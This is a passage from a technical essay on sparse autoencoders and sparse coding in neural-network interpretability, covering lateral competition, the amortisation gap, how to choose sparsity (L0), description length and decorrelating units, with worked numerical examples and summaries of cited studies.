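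Matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993, chooses units one at a time. It finds the unit that best matches the input, sets that unit's activation to the strength of the match, subtracts the unit's contribution from the input, and repeats with the remainder. Here it picks B, and nothing remains. The subtraction lowers every other unit's match by the chosen unit's activation times the overlap between the two units, which is exactly the inhibition in the LCA.

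Unlike the LCA, matching pursuit is greedy. On the input (1, 1), it first gives B an activation of 1.4. The remainder is (−0.12, 0.16), so it adds C at 0.16 and then stops, because no element has a positive match with what is left. It never reduces B, although 1.4 is now too much. In the LCA, B and C inhibit each other and settle at about 1.19 and 0.19. Neither method finds the simpler answer of A and C at full strength. Matching pursuit misses it because it chooses B first and keeps it, and the LCA misses it because A and C have a higher L1 penalty than B and C.

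Many SAEs instead keep the $k$ strongest responses and set the rest to zero. With $k = 2$ and tied weights, where the encoder uses the dictionary elements as its weights, this rule keeps A at 0.8 and B at 1.0. The reconstruction, (1.6, 0.6), overshoots because the rule doesn't subtract B's contribution before measuring A's response. Top-k selection is a form of competition, since a strong unit can push out a weaker one. But it ignores overlap, so it can keep two near-duplicates and drop an unrelated unit that explains another part of the input.

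A trained top-k autoencoder has separate encoder weights and can learn to correct for some of the overshoot, but the correction depends on the number of active units. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that the reconstruction can get worse when a top-k autoencoder uses more active units than it did in training. A further step of matching pursuit, by contrast, never increases the error.

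Clustering takes competition to its limit by assigning each input to a single winner. This works well when each input has one cause, but inputs that combine features require many clusters. If ten features can occur alone or in pairs, clustering needs 55 clusters to distinguish the possibilities, whereas a sparse code needs ten units.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build competition into a language model itself. They replaced the activation function in its feed-forward layers with

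$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that sum to 1, and each neuron's output is its value times its share. Values of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6 give outputs of about 0.26, 0.40 and 0.16, so the competition is weak. If the values are ten times larger, the outputs are about 0.9, 8.7 and 0.1, and one neuron dominates. As with top-k selection, the competition doesn't depend on how much the neurons overlap in what they represent.

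In randomised and blinded tests, Anthropic found that significantly more neurons in these models seemed to match an understandable concept on quick inspection, with little or no loss of performance. But the researchers also found signs that the new function made some features easier to read by hiding others. *Interpretability isn't free* quotes them as suspecting that many features essential to the model's performance were not aligned with any neuron. If so, the share of readable neurons could rise while the share of readable computation stays the same or falls. Researchers have since mostly turned to SAEs, which they use to extract features from a model's activity without changing the model, but the activity that an SAE fails to reconstruct may also contain essential features.

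The original SAE, with a rectifier and an L1 penalty, has an ordinary feed-forward encoder, so its units do not compete when it encodes an input. They compete only during training, when the reconstruction error adjusts all the weights together. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) describes pairs of units from the language model Gemma-2-2B with negatively correlated activations as rivals that suppress one another. But the encoder that produces these activations has no connection through which one unit could suppress another. Units for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would be negatively correlated just because few sentences mention both. Harshavardhan also pushed the model's activity along the difference between two rivals' dictionary elements, which changed the output for 20% of prompts, against 14% for random directions. This suggests that these directions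 have some influence on the model, but it does not show that the units inhibit each other.

### The amortisation gap

Running a competition for every input takes a lot of computation. Kasenbacher and colleagues, for example, allow the LCA 1,000 iterations per image. An SAE avoids this by encoding each input in one pass, but O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder always has an amortisation gap, even when the input contains enough information to determine the correct code.

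The example of three colours in two neurons, from the discussion of superposition, shows why. When red and green appear together, each reads only ½ because each lowers the other's reading by ½. When one colour appears alone, the rectifier removes the resulting −½ from the other's reading. The LCA handles this case well because red and green overlap negatively, so the inhibition term changes sign and each unit raises the other. With a threshold of 0.01, both settle at 0.98 and blue stays at 0.

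Different encoder weights would not fix the single pass. The red unit has to output 1 both for red alone and for red with green, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to green. By the same reasoning, it must be perpendicular to blue. In two dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a unit with zero weights cannot respond to red either.

O'Neill and colleagues prove the general case for $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, where $M < N$ and at least two features can be active together. In outline:

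1. Take $N$ inputs, each with one active feature, and write down the encoder's values before the rectifier in a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The encoder is linear up to this point and its inputs have only $M$ dimensions, so the table has rank at most $M$. (The rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows.)
2. For these inputs, the diagonal entries must equal the true activations, and all other entries must be zero or negative so that the rectifier removes them.
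3. Add any two of the inputs. Their rows add as well, and both units must still give their true activations. The two entries that link these units must therefore be exactly zero.
4. Repeating this for every pair leaves a table with non-zero entries only on its diagonal. Such a table has rank $N$, which contradicts the limit of $M$.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a one-pass encoder fails on some sparse codes, but not how many or how badly. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier work proved such encoders can succeed on most codes drawn from suitable random distributions, if training starts close enough to the true dictionary. The theorem's argument also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps, because it depends on everything before the rectifier being linear.

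Their experiments on artificial data roughly indicate the size of the gap. They generated 16 sparse features, three of them active at a time, and projected them into eight dimensions. They scored each method by pairing its units with the true features and averaging the absolute correlations across pairs, so a perfect score is 1. They compared an SAE with sparse coding and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder, whose extra hidden layer lets it compute more complicated functions of the input.

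Among encoders trained directly on the true codes, the largest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE, and its advantage grew slightly with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When every method was given the true dictionary and had to find only the activations, the best one started from the SAE's activations and optimised them separately for each input. This is good evidence for the amortisation gap, because the dictionary was the same for every method.

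When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the others. Both sparse coding and the MLP recovered the dictionary about 10% better than the SAE. The encoder therefore affects what the units represent as well as how accurately they respond. When some features were much more common than others, as seems likely in language, sparse coding still led, but by less, and scores for all methods fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. The slower methods thus came closer to the true features but remained far from recovering them fully.

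### Better codes and more interpretable units

O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether the advantage holds in a real language model. They trained an SAE, an MLP encoder and a version of the LCA on activity from the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text and dictionaries of 16,896 elements. For 500 randomly chosen units from each method, GPT-4o wrote a description based on the ten examples that activated the unit most strongly and the tokens the unit made more or less likely. A second copy of GPT-4o used the description to predict which new examples would activate the unit. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of activating examples it found with the share of its positive predictions that were right.

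| | SAE | MLP encoder | LCA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Mean number of active units | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Units that never activate | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median F1 score | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

Sparse coding did best on the artificial data, but here the method with explicit competition had the highest reconstruction error and was no easier to interpret than the plain SAE. This is weak evidence against competition, because this version of the LCA took 100 gradient steps per batch and never set an activation exactly to zero. The 18.6 active units are those above a cutoff of 0.00001 that the researchers applied afterwards, which a properly converged LCA would not need. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the LCA's low score to poor training.

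The MLP result is harder to explain. Its units don't inhibit one another, but a hidden layer lets a unit's activation depend on combinations of evidence, so the encoder could learn something close to explaining away, though nobody has shown that it did. O'Neill and colleagues say that the cause of its advantage needs investigation. The result is evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder must produce less readable units. Such an encoder might still find features in the activity that the language model doesn't use. The result doesn't address this possibility, because a description can predict a unit's activations perfectly whether or not the model uses the feature.

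O'Neill and colleagues report that Klindt, Sanborn and others (2023) found K-means, a standard clustering method, did better than SAEs on quantitative measures of interpretability in image-recognition networks. K-means assigns each input to a single cluster, which conveys much less about the input than several active units can, so the more restrictive code produced the more interpretable units. If that holds generally, stronger competition might make units easier to interpret partly by leaving out what is hard to describe, as softmax linear units may have done.

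Matching pursuit offers a cleaner comparison because it actually subtracts and produces exact zeros. Costa and colleagues built an autoencoder, MP-SAE, whose encoder runs a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps. Their test data contained 20 known concepts in a hierarchy, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Standard and top-k SAEs confused children with their parents. An SAE with a training objective designed for hierarchies kept the levels apart but distorted the relations among siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling relations when siblings had low or moderate overlap, but failed when the overlap was high. On activity from four image models, it also explained more of the variance than the other SAEs with a similar number of active units.

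A companion study, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain how. Costa and colleagues trained the same kinds of autoencoder on images of handwritten digits and found that one-pass encoders favour dictionaries with little overlap. This makes sense, because a one-pass encoder cannot correct for overlap once it receives the input. MP-SAE learned elements that overlapped more, but the ones it used together on any one image overlapped less. The study measures overlap with the Babel function, the largest total overlap between one element and a given number of others. For A, B and C, the value for two others is 1.4, because B overlaps with A by 0.8 and with C by 0.6. That much overlap is a problem for a one-pass encoder, but matching pursuit can use such a dictionary because, after choosing B, it fits only what B leaves out.

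On the digits, MP-SAE tended to select an element resembling a whole, idealised digit first and then refine it with pen strokes. Costa and colleagues suggest that this coarse-to-fine order may be easier to interpret, but it may also make individual units harder to describe. A pen stroke selected late represents a difference between the actual digit and the idealised one, so the same stroke could mean different things after a 3 and after an 8. Someone who labels the unit from its strongest examples, without knowing which units came before it, could miss this.

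Neither study asked people or language models to rate the units. The closest test of meaning used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a shared space. Most units in standard SAEs responded almost exclusively to pictures or almost exclusively to captions, while many MP-SAE units responded to both. This is encouraging, because a unit for dogs should respond to both a photograph of a dog and the word "dog". But the measure compares only the average activation on pictures with the average on captions, so a unit that responded to photographs of dogs and captions about trains could score just as well. Costa and colleagues do not claim that MP-SAE is a better design in general, and they warn that it may be poorly suited to features without a hierarchy.

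The most direct reason to expect competition to help with interpretation is that it makes units more selective, an effect Paiton and colleagues examined in LCA networks trained on natural images. If a unit applies a fixed function to its match with the input, changing the input in a direction perpendicular to the unit's weights doesn't change its activation. Without competition, unit A, with a threshold of 0.1, responds at 0.9 to its own element (1, 0), but also to (1, 0.75) and (1, 100). In the LCA, A still responds at 0.9 to (1, 0), but its activation on (1, 0.75) is zero, because that input is a scaled-up version of B's element.

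To see whether this happens in general, Paiton and colleagues measured each of 100 units in 600 two-dimensional slices of image space, using 54 million images at each dictionary size. In nearly all the slices related to the training data, the LCA units responded less as the input moved away from their own element, and the effect was stronger in more overcomplete dictionaries. The units were also more sharply tuned to gratings, and small changes designed to fool the network affected them less. Changes that did alter a unit's activation tended to lie along directions meaningful in the images.

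This makes a dictionary element a better guide to what its unit responds to. If a competing unit is strongly active, the input probably contains something that looks like its element, whereas a feed-forward unit may be responding to an input that mostly consists of something else. This helps anyone trying to label units, although lateral inhibition is not the only way to make units selective. In a simulation of spiking neurons, *Sparse Coding and Temporal Pattern Learning Co-Mediated by Dual Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (2026) reports fairly high lifetime sparseness even with lateral inhibition switched off, which it attributes to neurons becoming less responsive as they fire. A selective unit can also misidentify the causes of an input. When A and C cause the input (0.8, 0.6), B wrongly responds because the input matches its element perfectly.

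## Choosing how sparse the code should be

Every form of competition described so far needs a setting that controls how many units stay active: the threshold in the LCA, the number of steps in matching pursuit, and $k$ in top-k selection. This setting affects what the units represent, because sparsity is the part of the objective that favours some directions over others.

### Why sparsity picks out particular directions

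Suppose a code reconstructs each input as $x = \Phi a$ and is trained only to minimize reconstruction error. For any rotation $R$, replacing the dictionary with $\Phi R^\top$ and the activations with $Ra$ gives the same reconstruction, because $R^\top R = I$. The sum of the squared activations also stays the same. The new units are blends of the old ones, so a label that fits a unit in one version usually fits no unit in the other, even though both versions have the same reconstruction error. Penalizing the number of nonzero activations or the sum of their absolute values favors the sparse version, because most rotations make a sparse code denser.

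Suppose two independent sources are each zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. If each unit follows one source, 0.20 units are active on average, and the mean L1 norm is also 0.20. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one unit measure $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and the other $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. On the 18% of inputs with exactly one source present, both units are then active, each with a strength of about 0.71. On the 1% with both sources present, one unit has a strength of about 1.41 and the other is inactive. The mean number of active units therefore rises to 2 × 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.37, and the mean L1 norm to about 0.27.

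The rotated units are still uncorrelated, because the sources have equal variance and their contributions to the correlation cancel. Correlations alone therefore give no reason to prefer the original axes, but the code along those axes has fewer active units and a lower L1.

This works only because the sources are sparse. If they followed bell curves of equal width, the cloud of data points would look the same from every angle, and no penalty could find the original axes. Graham stresses that no code is sparse for every possible input, and gives the example of white-noise images, which lack the sparse structure of natural scenes.

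### Penalties, fixed budgets and thresholds

With an L1 penalty, researchers choose its weight and find out afterwards how many units are active. The penalty also shrinks every surviving activation by the threshold $\lambda$, as in the LCA. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a match of 1.0 loses a fifth of its strength and a match of 0.4 loses half, so the penalty distorts the relative strengths of the units.

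Top-k selection fixes the number of active units directly and doesn't shrink their activations, but it allows every input the same number of units. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $b \times k$ strongest activations across a batch of $b$ inputs, so some inputs can use more units than others. The number for one input then depends on which others are in the batch, so researchers replace the rule with a single fixed threshold after training. A JumpReLU autoencoder instead learns a threshold for each unit during training. It leaves activations above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A penalty in the training objective still controls the overall sparsity. Training has to approximate the gradient because the output jumps at the threshold.

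The table applies these rules to a strong input and a faint one. The column headings give each input's matches with three perpendicular elements. BatchTopK treats the two inputs as one batch.

| Rule | Strong input (1.0, 0.6, 0.4) | Faint input (0.3, 0.1, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0, 0 |
| Top-k, $k = 2$ | 1.0, 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 2$ | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
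| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.2 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

Top-k drops a real component of the strong input and keeps a negligible one of the faint input. A reader of the code can therefore infer little about how much a unit contributes from the fact that it is active.

### Too many active units, and too few

In the two-source example, a budget of two units per input is too large to identify the sources, because the original and rotated axes both reconstruct every input perfectly. A budget of one is too small for inputs that contain both sources, but it still identifies the sources because the original axes give the lower error. They lose one source when both are present, for a mean squared error of 0.01, while the rotated axes fail whenever exactly one source is present, for a mean squared error of 0.09.

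Now suppose each source is present on 70% of inputs, an average of 1.4 sources per input. If only one unit can be active per input, the original axes have a mean error of 0.49 and the rotated axes 0.21, because a rotated unit can represent both sources at once. Training would then favour units that mix the sources. The two errors are equal when each source is present on half the inputs, which is when the average number of sources per input equals the number of units allowed to be active.

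*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports both kinds of error in larger artificial datasets. In one dataset, each input combines an average of 11 out of 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, they learned many features correctly but mixed others. With an L0 of 5, every unit was a mixture.

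A smaller test shows that the mixing depends on how features occur together. Five features were each present 40% of the time, and the first tended to occur with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of the true 2. Training moved it away from that solution, and the units for the other four features each came to include some of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those units included a negative amount of it. Most pairs of topics in text rarely occur together, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect many meaningless negative components, such as a unit for French poetry that partly represents the absence of Harry Potter.

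When L0 is too low, the training objective favors an incorrect dictionary. On the 50-feature data with an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so a better starting point or longer training doesn't help. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower curve, but where L0 is too low, this method would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

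An L0 that is too high is also easier to correct than one that is too low. The autoencoder still learned the true features when L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but many units stayed wrong when it was raised from 2 to 11. Starting too high is therefore safer when the right value is uncertain.

### Looking for the right L0 without knowing the features

In a language model, nobody knows how many features are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic based on the dictionary alone. If many units have absorbed some of the same features, their elements will point in more similar directions, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of elements should be lowest at the correct L0. For $h$ elements $\phi_i$, it is

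$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\phi_i, \phi_j)\right|$$

On the 50-feature data, this similarity was lowest at an L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained autoencoders with 32,768 units on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on over 100 sparse-probing tasks, in which a classifier must recognise a labelled concept from a few units, peaked around the same L0. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that most are too sparse.

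The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but neither can show that 200 is correct. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve was almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the diagnostic mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The diagnostic also relies on the true features being nearly perpendicular. If two real features have similar directions, a correct dictionary must include that overlap, so choosing the dictionary with the least overlap would penalize the correct one.

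A single L0 may not suit every unit. On one Gemma layer with an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some units had become purer and others more mixed. They suspect that this L0 was too high for some units and too low for others. This would help explain why JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a separate threshold for each unit, did much better than BatchTopK on the probing tasks at high L0.

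Scores based on written descriptions suggest a lower L0. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) compares top-k and BatchTopK autoencoders with 32 and 128 active units by testing how well a language model's description of a unit predicts where the unit fires, and the sparser versions scored higher. Both results could be right, because the test measures when a unit is active, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are worried about mixing in the unit's dictionary element. A unit might fire only on French poetry and still have an element that is partly the reverse of Harry Potter. Its description would score well, but adding its element to the model's activity would also push the model away from Harry Potter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures are one reason attempts to steer models with individual units often disappoint.

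### When the best reconstruction mixes concepts

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) explains the mixing in terms of data compression. The rate is the mean number of active units, and the distortion is the mean squared reconstruction error. The paper adds a measure of polysemanticity to these two standard quantities. Each unit's score is 1 minus the squared cosine between its element and the closest true concept, and the measure is the average score over units. The average is 0 if every element matches one concept, and a unit that blends two perpendicular concepts equally scores 0.5.

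Mencattini and colleagues' smallest example has three concepts and two units, both of which can be active at once. Suppose that out of 100 pictures, eight show a dog and a leash, two show only a dog, two show only a leash, ten show a train, and the rest show none of these. Two pure units can cover any two concepts, but they miss the third in all ten pictures that contain it. If one unit instead represents "dog and leash" and the other represents trains, they make only four errors, on the pictures with only a dog or only a leash. In general, they show that the joint unit does better than a pure unit for dogs if dogs appear with leashes more often than without them.

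Adding a third unit would solve the problem here only if the code may use two units at once, which is enough because no picture contains more than two concepts. If the code may use only one at a time, three pure units make eight errors, one for each picture with both a dog and a leash. Replacing the pure leash unit with the joint unit reduces the errors to two. A low L0 can therefore produce mixed units even when the dictionary is large enough for pure ones.

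In these examples, the choice of unit depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on how correlated they are. If dogs and leashes each appeared in 60% of pictures, independently, they would be uncorrelated. But dogs would appear with a leash in 36% of pictures and without one in only 24%, so the joint unit would still be better than a pure one. If dogs instead appeared in 10% of pictures and leashes in 4%, always with a dog, the two would be strongly correlated. But dogs would usually appear without a leash, so the pure dog unit would be better. Mencattini and colleagues therefore regard correlation as at best a proxy for the real cause.

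Mencattini and colleagues prove a general theorem that requiring purer units can never reduce the rate needed for a given distortion. This holds for any dataset because adding a requirement can't improve the best available option, but the rate may not increase at all. Their stronger results, which quantify the increase, assume perpendicular concepts that are simply present or absent, and dictionary elements that are plain sums of concepts. They say that these results describe principles and are not exact accounts of real autoencoders. They also trained top-k autoencoders on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions and found, as expected, that purer units came with either more active units or more error.

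The same pattern appears in an application to images. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, changed the training objective to take account of neighbouring patches, which often show the same object. This improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings. On a real image model, the units matched whole regions better, but the reconstruction was worse.

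Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello also use their theorem to judge existing measures of interpretability, but less convincingly. They compared pairs of published autoencoders for Gemma in which one matched or beat the other on both the number of active units and the error, and beat it on at least one. They argue that the better autoencoder in each pair should be more polysemantic. An automated interpretation score gave the opposite order in 89% of pairs of top-k autoencoders, so they conclude that the score may be unreliable. But the theorem is about the purest autoencoder possible within each budget, not any two particular autoencoders. One that uses more units and still reconstructs worse may have been trained badly, and then there is no reason to expect its units to be purer.

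### Units that are active much of the time

All this assumes that the causes worth finding are sparse. Yet trained autoencoders regularly contain units active on 10 to 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words), and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether such units are by-products of training. They took an autoencoder for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed from the model's activity all the directions its dense units covered, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder had almost no dense units. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser units, the new autoencoder did have dense units. The density therefore comes from the model's activity.

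Sun and colleagues also found roles for some of these units. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text, which is information a model can use at every step. In the late layer, 21 dense units, about a fifth of the total, raise or lower the chance of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing it makes the model's predictions more certain. A penalty that eliminated dense units could hide all of these roles.

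Other dense units are hard to describe with one label each. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs of units whose meaning seems to depend on the text. In one passage, one unit in a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In a different passage, the same two units separated healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers steered the model with such pairs, a language-model judge could usually match the resulting text to one of the two topics from the same passage. It could not decide in 2 to 5% of cases, compared with 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages. These units may work like labels for "the current topic" and "the other topic", which a description based on top examples from many texts would not capture.

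Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense units, and some of the rest may be noisy collections of sparse features. Sun and colleagues also warn that the dense units may cover the right directions as a group without each matching one real variable. The two-source example shows why this is likely. Once each source is present on more than about 59% of inputs, the rotated axes have a lower L1 than the original ones, so the penalty can favour the wrong axes for dense sources. Removing the whole group of directions, as Sun and colleagues did, cannot reveal this error.

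Many dense units come in pairs with nearly opposite elements. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives this from the objective for data that vary along a single line. An autoencoder's reconstruction starts from a constant offset, and the units represent departures from it. When the penalty weight is very small, the best offset is the median, because it has the smallest total distance to the data. If a variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median is that minimum, so all departures go in one direction and one unit is enough. If the variable is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median lies inside the range, so the code needs one unit for each direction.

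For example, take five inputs with values 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. With an offset of 0, one unit can represent them with a total activation of 6. With an offset of 1, the total falls to 5, but a second unit has to represent the two zeros. That unit is active exactly when the underlying variable is absent. Someone who labelled it from its top examples might look for a concept present in all of them, although they share only the absence of that variable.

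This matches what Sun and colleagues observed, including that no dense unit was active more than half the time. Dorrell also notes that the pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative activations. His derivation covers one isolated variable and a perfectly optimised code, so it doesn't show that every opposed pair in a language model represents a single variable. But it gives researchers a reason to examine the units in such a pair together before labelling either.

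### Counting bits instead of active units

The sparsity penalty also does not limit the size of the dictionary. Dorrell notes that a new element pointing straight at an input can displace any two units active on it, as B displaced A and C in the LCA example. With enough units, one of the best solutions gives every input its own element. That code is as sparse as possible, but it memorises the data without explaining it.

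Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to minimise description length instead, meaning the number of bits needed to send the code to someone who already has the dictionary. If each activation takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $D$ elements, an upper limit for one input is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

because the message has to say which units are active as well as how strongly. For a published autoencoder for GPT-2 with 65 active units out of 25,000, and 7 bits per activation, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active unit, so it would pay only if it reduced L0 from 65 to about 62.

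Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with two extremes. The first sends GPT-2's 768 neuron activations directly, which takes 5,376 bits. The second uses a dictionary with one element for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, for which they report 13,993 bits. Their own formula gives only about 2,006 bits for the second, so they seem to have multiplied two terms that they should have added. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin than they report, and it loses 7% of the variance while the two extremes lose none. A stronger objection to the second extreme is that its dictionary would be impossibly large to send. The formula leaves out the size of the dictionary because it is negligible for an ordinary dictionary and a large dataset.

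In a test on handwritten digits, researchers compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Those with many active units and small dictionaries learned dots and fragments, while those with few active units and large dictionaries learned something close to whole digits. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and it learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This is the result one would hope for, but it rests on the researchers' own inspection of the dictionary elements.

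Minimising description length is also less likely than minimising L0 to produce separate units for combinations of concepts, a form of feature splitting. Suppose dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of pictures, independently. Separate units for "dog only", "leash only" and "both" lower the mean L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, but raise the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. With the earlier numbers, where eight pictures in 100 show both, the three-unit code takes only 0.685 bits, so it now has the lower description length as well as the lower L0. Description length therefore penalises units for accidental combinations but not for frequent ones, which may still be two concepts.

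Another limitation, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, is that description length can compare only autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error. It therefore cannot select L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because changing L0 also changes the error. It is more useful for comparing different kinds of code at the same error. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses it to compare ordinary autoencoders with codes that switch on small groups of directions together. The grouped codes described an image model's activity in fewer bits at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and groups of two to four directions did best. Some visual concepts may therefore need several numbers each, and a count of active units would treat each such concept as several.

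A short description can still be hard to read, as with Barlow's fibre that fires when A and B differ. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each unit without reference to the others. They argue that any code whose reconstruction is a weighted sum meets this condition. But MP-SAE also reconstructs its input as a weighted sum of pen strokes, yet the meaning of a stroke can depend on the units chosen before it.

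## Reducing correlation between units when the causes are themselves related

A unit can be interpreted on its own only if the other units don't affect what it means. Researchers usually try to achieve this by making units less correlated. But when they argue for this approach, they often conflate uncorrelated activations, independent activations and dissimilar dictionary elements.

### Correlation, dependence and overlap

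Two units have uncorrelated activations if the average of their product equals the product of their averages:

$$E[a_i a_j] = E[a_i]\,E[a_j]$$

Independence is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, because knowing the activations of some units must not help predict the others. Suppose units A and B each fire on half of all inputs, independently, and unit C fires when exactly one of A and B does, like Barlow's output fibre. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet any two units determine the third. Dissimilarity, by contrast, is a property of the dictionary, so the overlap between two elements is the same for any data.

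Each property supports a different claim about interpretability. If activations are uncorrelated, no unit duplicates another, which is why Kim and colleagues took low cross-correlations as a good sign. If they are independent, a person can label a unit from examples without being misled by other units that tend to be active at the same time. When dogs usually appear with leashes, the strongest examples for a dog unit mostly show both, and the labeller can't tell which one the unit represents. Dissimilar elements matter most for changing a unit, because adding its element to a network's activity also changes the reading along every element that overlaps with it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the overlap between every pair of elements for this reason, aiming to intervene on one feature at a time.

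One of these properties can hold without the other. In the earlier example of 100 pictures, eight show a dog and a leash, two show only a dog and two show only a leash. Dogs and leashes then have a correlation of 0.78, even if a network represents them in perpendicular directions. Directions can also easily have low overlap without being meaningful. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. Overlap does little harm between units that are never active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) shows that interference between two elements during training depends on both the angle between them and how often they are active together.

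### Suppressing units that fire together

Földiák (1990), in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*, built a network that learns to decorrelate its activations. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between units that are active together. Földiák used a rule of this kind for the connections from the input, and the opposite, an anti-Hebbian rule, for the connections among the units. If $y_i$ is 1 when unit $i$ fires and 0 otherwise, the lateral connection $w_{ij}$ and the threshold $t_i$ change after each input by

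$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\alpha\,(y_i y_j - p^2), \qquad \Delta t_i = \gamma\,(y_i - p)$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which each unit should fire, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the speed of learning. A unit that fires more often than $p$ gets a higher threshold. Two units that fire together more often than $p^2$, the rate expected by chance, inhibit each other more strongly. Once learning settles, each unit fires at rate $p$ and each such pair fires together at rate $p^2$, so their activations are uncorrelated. Földiák didn't allow lateral connections to become positive, so the rule removes only positive correlations. For example, units for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would still fire together less often than chance.

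Földiák's units learn how strongly to inhibit each other from how often they are active together, so two units can inhibit each other even if they respond to entirely different parts of the input. In the LCA, by contrast, the overlap between two units' dictionary elements determines how strongly they inhibit each other.

Földiák tested the network on the images of horizontal and vertical lines that Saund later made denser, and the units came to represent individual lines. The lines appeared independently, so it was right for their units to be uncorrelated. But uncorrelated units cannot accurately represent correlated causes, such as dogs and leashes. With $p = 0.1$, the rule allows a dog unit and a leash unit to fire together on 1% of pictures, although 8% show both. Each unit must still fire on 10% of pictures, so at least one of them fires on 19%. Only 12% of pictures show a dog or a leash,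 so on at least 7% a unit fires when neither is there.

SAILnet, which Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) introduced in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, applies similar rules to simulated neurons that communicate by spikes. Each connection changes using only information available there, as connections in a brain presumably must. Trained on natural photographs, the network developed receptive fields with a variety of shapes, like those of simple cells in the visual cortex.

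Zylberberg and colleagues first whitened the photographs, removing the correlations between pixels and giving every direction in the data the same variance. SAILnet needs this step because its neurons learn from the input itself. In Olshausen and Field's algorithm, each element moves towards whatever the whole code has failed to reconstruct, but a SAILnet neuron has no access to that error. Most of the variance in raw photographs comes from broad areas of light and dark, so many neurons would tend to learn the same coarse patterns. Whitening removes this tendency, but as with the two rotated sources, sparsity is still needed to select among the many sets of uncorrelated axes.

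### Keeping dictionary elements apart

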